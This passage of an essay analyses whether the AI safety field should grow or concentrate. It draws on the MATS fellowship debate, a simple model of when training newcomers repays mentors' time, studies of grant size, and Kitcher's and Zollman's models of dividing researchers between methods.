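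On naive and deferential thinking, Kidd said that after a month fellows had to write a plan that named the threat they were working on and explained how their project would help. MATS also told them to learn their mentors' views without simply adopting them. One reader thought that discouraging deference could make naive thinking worse, because newcomers often pick up naive views by relying on one another instead of on experienced people.

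Kidd estimated that one more typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". In the LessWrong discussion of Bergal's post, someone from MATS put the figure closer to 100 and reported that eight times as many alumni had safety jobs as capabilities jobs. At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

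Another commenter considered a much harsher case, in which MATS adds 500 people to a pool of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 500 to a pool of 1,000 safety researchers. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This ratio is an imperfect measure, because the extra capabilities researchers also bring dangerous AI closer. But if progress is proportional to the number of people, dangerous AI would arrive about 5 per cent sooner and safety work would go 50 per cent faster, so the field would still get about 43 per cent more safety work done before it arrived.

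These averages leave out founders. One commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in AI risk. The commenter thought that, counting those companies, such efforts have probably done far more harm than good. Others replied that the same efforts produced the movement that now warns about the risks, and that the world would be less aware of them without it. One also argued that AI now attracts so much money that future recruitment will speed up its development much less than past recruitment did. That makes the past harm a poor guide to the effect of another fellowship today.

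### When a newcomer repays the cost of training

The two sides often assume different time horizons. Suppose that training one newcomer costs 0.15 of a mentor's yearly output, and that after a year the newcomer has a 50 per cent chance of producing 0.3 a year. On average that is 0.15 a year, so the newcomer repays the cost two years after the start. In general:

repayment time = L + C / (p × q)

L is the number of years before the newcomer produces anything, C the cost of training, p the chance of success and q the yearly output of a newcomer who succeeds. If the work has to be finished within T years, and T is longer than L, the average net gain is:

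net gain = p × q × (T − L) − C

The table keeps the cost at 0.15 and the output at 0.3. Gains and losses are in years of a mentor's output.

| Chance of success | Lag | Cost repaid after | Net gain by year 2 | By year 3 | By year 5 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 2 years | 0 | +0.15 | +0.45 | +1.20 |
| 25% | 1 year | 3 years | −0.08 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.53 |
| 10% | 1 year | 6 years | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
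| 50% | 2 years | 3 years | −0.15 | 0 | +0.30 | +1.05 |
| 50% | 3 years | 4 years | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.90 |

Training adds more research than it displaces in every row over a ten-year horizon, but in none of them over a two-year horizon. If the deadline is 18 months away and the lag is a year, even a newcomer who is certain to succeed will only make up for the research displaced by their training.

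The calculation should count only the increase in a fellow's chance of success that comes from training. If 50 per cent of a programme's fellows succeed but 30 per cent would have succeeded without it, the programme has added 20 percentage points, and its cost takes three and a half years to repay.

On the other hand, 0.15 of a mentor's working year may be too high an estimate for a fellowship. That is about six hours a week for a year, which would suit a beginner in a permanent job. The median MATS fellow got two hours of mentoring a week. If that gave the same chance of success, a year of it would take 0.05 of a mentor's year, and the fellow would make up for that time after 16 months.

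Nobody knows when the deadline is, and that uncertainty favours training. Suppose it is equally likely to be 18 months or ten years away. In the basic example, training loses 0.075 in the first case and gains 1.2 in the second. Training is therefore the better choice unless the same amount of research matters more than 16 times as much when the deadline is short. Some people believe something like that, because a field with ten years might solve the problem even without the extra research.

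Automation can also set the deadline. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that about half the people who started in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter expected AI to outperform top experts in 2028, about two years later, which is when the basic example breaks even. Someone else replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. With a lag of six months, the example would break even at 18 months. The argument is also weaker for people who go into policy or communications.

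MATS has drawn the opposite lesson from short timelines. It said in 2023 that it aimed to get as many people working in parallel as was prudent, that this mattered more if time was short, and that a longer timeline would favour slower, more careful work. Both arguments can be right, but for different recruits. When time is short, extra people working in parallel are very useful if they can already do research, but a beginner who needs two years to learn is not much help.

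### Three meanings of concentration

People who want the field to concentrate may mean that it should have fewer researchers, fewer research directions, or more support for each researcher. The field can do any one of these without the others. A funder who gives each researcher more computing power can afford fewer researchers, but could still spread them over many directions. The field could also drop half its directions and double its number of researchers. The repayment example concerns only the number of people, and most studies of research grants concern only how much support each researcher gets.

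Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the grants and publications of 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They modelled a researcher's impact as:

impact = a × funding^b

If impact is proportional to grant size raised to the power b, and b is less than 1, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact, so two small grants achieve more than one large grant with the same total. For the number of papers by animal biologists, b was 0.40, so dividing a grant equally between two of them would yield about 52 per cent more papers.

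Fortin and Currie also looked for outstanding papers, because some funders would accept fewer papers in return for a great one. A researcher with twice the average grant would be expected to have a best paper with 58 per cent more citations than that of a researcher with an average grant. But that paper would have 14 per cent fewer citations than the more cited of the best papers by two researchers who each had half the large grant. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the differences in impact, so a lot depended on who the researcher was, and two grants gave the funder two chances of picking somebody exceptional.

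Their results for total citations are weaker. In chemistry b was 1.14, and they could not rule out a value of 1, at which large and small grants do equally well, in any of the three disciplines. But researchers whose grants grew did not, on average, have more impact afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of money was holding them back.

Most other studies agree. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 publications, including 19 studies of how grant size affects performance. In 17 of these, larger grants had no effect, had a negative effect, or brought gains that levelled off or shrank above a certain size. The other two found benefits but didn't check whether those benefits levelled off. Several studies found that groups of about five to eight people were the most productive.

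The amount of funding at which returns fall seems to vary a lot. At one American institute, laboratories gained little from funding above about $300,000 a year and produced less above $750,000 a year. At another, returns diminished only above $4.5 million, but that amount is for a whole grant, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that most countries and fields should concentrate funding less, but that grants can also be too small to be efficient. They warn that the evidence comes mainly from North American biomedicine and is based mainly on counts of papers and citations. Ten of the 24 studies with data on funding and performance used simple correlations, which don't adjust for other differences between researchers.

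An alignment funder shouldn't apply these results directly. The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, and the researchers already had university jobs. An independent alignment researcher may live on the grant. Suppose that each person needs an amount f for salary, and that only the money above it buys research, with the same diminishing returns as before. The grant that achieves the most per dollar is then:

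best grant = f / (1 − b)

With a salary of $150,000, the best grant is $250,000 if b is 0.4 and $750,000 if b is 0.8. A theorist who gains almost nothing from extra money needs little more than a salary. So a funder could accept all the findings of the grant studies and still be right to give an experimental group a large grant. Small grants make most sense for professors and others whose employers already pay them.

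### Dividing people between directions

Philosophers of science have studied the second kind of concentration, on fewer directions. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed that a field can divide its researchers badly even if each of them chooses sensibly. In Kitcher's example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they still have not found the structure.

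Kitcher supposes that a method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few people and then levels off:

chance of success = P × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of people using the method, P is its chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly it responds to more of them. If a field has N people and at most one of two methods can work, the best number to put on the more promising one is:

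n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k

Suppose that the better method would have a 60 per cent chance of success with unlimited people, the worse one would have 20 per cent, and k is 0.03. A field of 100 people should put 68 on the better method and 32 on the other. Its chance of success is then about 65 per cent, compared with 57 per cent if everyone works on the better method. A field of 36 or fewer should put everyone on the better method. A field of 600 should divide almost equally, with 318 on the better method and 282 on the other, because by then another person adds very little to either.

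The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of researchers. In Kitcher's second formula, the chance of success rises slowly at first as people join, then quickly, and stops rising once the method is fully staffed. If full staffing takes 60 people, a field of 60 has a 60 per cent chance of success when everyone works on the better method and a 40 per cent chance when they split evenly. A field of 120 can fully staff both methods and has an 80 per cent chance. A small field may therefore have to concentrate on one method until it has grown enough to staff a second fully.

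Sciences have sometimes benefited from a stubborn minority. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to show that continents couldn't move, but a few geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if everyone had given up on it.

Kitcher's calculation assumes that everyone agrees on the odds and can recognise a correct answer, but alignment researchers disagree on the odds and can't reliably recognise a correct answer. Their disagreement at least means that they will spread out to some extent without a planner. A funder who wants a different division will find it easiest to influence people at the beginning of their careers. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that scientists are hard to move from one method to another, and therefore stresses well-planned training. Fellowships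 that place newcomers with mentors already influence how researchers are divided, whether or not their organisers intend this.

### When everyone hears the news at once

A field that starts with several directions can still abandon a good one too soon. In Zollman's (2007) computer simulations, scientists learn from their own and their colleagues' results, and each tries whichever option currently looks better. If the better option happens to produce poor results early and everyone hears about them, they may all drop it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In some settings, a community is therefore more likely to reach the right answer when its members know less about one another's results, but it also takes longer.

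Suppose an old method works half the time and a new one works 60 per cent of the time, though nobody knows this yet. A team tries the new method three times and drops it if it fails at least twice. If everyone copies that team, the field has a 35 per cent chance of losing the better method. If four teams each run their own three trials before hearing about the others, the chance that all four drop it is less than 2 per cent, but the field has to run four times as many trials.

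The usual historical example is the peptic ulcer. In the standard account, doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large mid-century study found no bacteria in the stomach, and decades passed before others showed that the idea was right. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines whether that study was why doctors gave up the idea, so the example may be less clear-cut than the standard account suggests.

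Other philosophers who work with these models have argued against cutting communication in practice, because the benefit appears only under some assumptions. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that whatever keeps scientists' approaches diverse can delay agreement on a successful theory. Zollman (2010) found that either limiting information or giving scientists extreme initial opinions can preserve diversity, but doing both preserves it for so long that the community does worse than with either alone.

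Secrecy would be a particularly bad way to keep alignment research diverse, since researchers need to hear quickly when a model behaves dangerously or a safeguard fails. A funder can preserve much of the same diversity by paying some researchers to continue a direction after most others have left. Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully, and they may well be right. But if a dozen good researchers still believe in the original aim, funding them for a few years would be a cheap precaution against a shared mistake.

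### Policies between the extremes

The field can grow in some ways while it concentrates in others. The table compares four mixed policies.

| Policy | Works best if | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grow mentors before fellows | The deadline is at least several years away | The extra fellows start too late |
| Recruit senior people | The deadline is short | They leave equally useful work elsewhere |
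| Staff several rival directions properly | Experts disagree about what will work | Some of the directions are hopeless |
| Make growth reversible | Future funding is uncertain | Good people want more security |

Waiting for more mentors is worthwhile only if it improves training. Suppose a newcomer who starts today has a 25 per cent chance of success because mentors are overstretched, while one who starts next year, when more mentors are available, would have a 50 per cent chance. With the same costs and one-year lag as before and a five-year deadline, starting today adds 0.15 and waiting adds 0.30. With a three-year deadline, both break even. With a shorter deadline, both produce a net loss, and waiting produces the larger one.

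The field could get more mentors and managers from among its existing researchers. Bergal thinks many recent recruits to organisations such as Apollo, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help to lead organisations that train others, and would do more good that way. Shlegeris wasn't sure how many of them could do it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field does too little of this work, but put more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. Greenblatt's version seems safer when mentors are scarce, because it keeps experienced people close to the problems they are teaching and lets them return to full-time research if the training doesn't work. Experienced managers from other fields could help too, since 80,000 Hours reports that researchers sometimes have to manage people because nobody else is available.

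Senior recruits look best when time is short. Suppose that inducting one takes 0.1 of a mentor's yearly output, and that after six months the recruit has a 60 per cent chance of producing 0.8 a year in the same units. The recruit's expected output makes up for the mentor's lost work in less than nine months. By the end of three years the average net gain is 1.1, about seven times the gain from the newcomer in the basic example. Even at several times the salary, the senior recruit could be the better use of money. But such people already have good jobs. If a recruit was already doing safety research worth 0.5 a year, the field loses 1.5 over the three years, which is more than it gains.

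The alignment field may already have enough people to pursue many research directions. If each direction had three independent teams of seven, so that one team's bad luck wouldn't end the work, the 604 people in McAleese's 2025 headcount could fill 28 directions. People can't be reassigned that freely, and some directions need far more of them than others, but the estimate suggests that funders who want more variety don't have to wait for the field to double. They could direct new recruits to promising approaches that have only two or three people rather than to those that already have 100. Promising three or four years of funding would give each approach time to work, especially if its researchers said at the start what result would lead them to give up.

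Fast growth is less risky if the field can slow down again without ruining people's careers. Programmes can offer fixed-term places, and funders can set aside the full cost of each position before advertising it. Funders can also support academics who add alignment to their existing work and could drop it later. A reader of Bergal's post suggested insuring people who leave good jobs to start training programmes. If the project failed and they couldn't find other decent work, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, or at most $300,000 a person. If one in five claimed $5,000 a month for six months, the average cost would be $6,000 per insured person, which is very little for a funder who is short of founders. The same insurance could cover senior researchers who move into alignment from secure jobs.

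Some effects of growth would last even if a programme later shrank. Alumni might have started companies that make AI more capable, or new organisations might have spent years hiring to low standards. So a programme that expands quickly has more reason to worry about whom it helps to found organisations than about whether every fellow finds a safety job.
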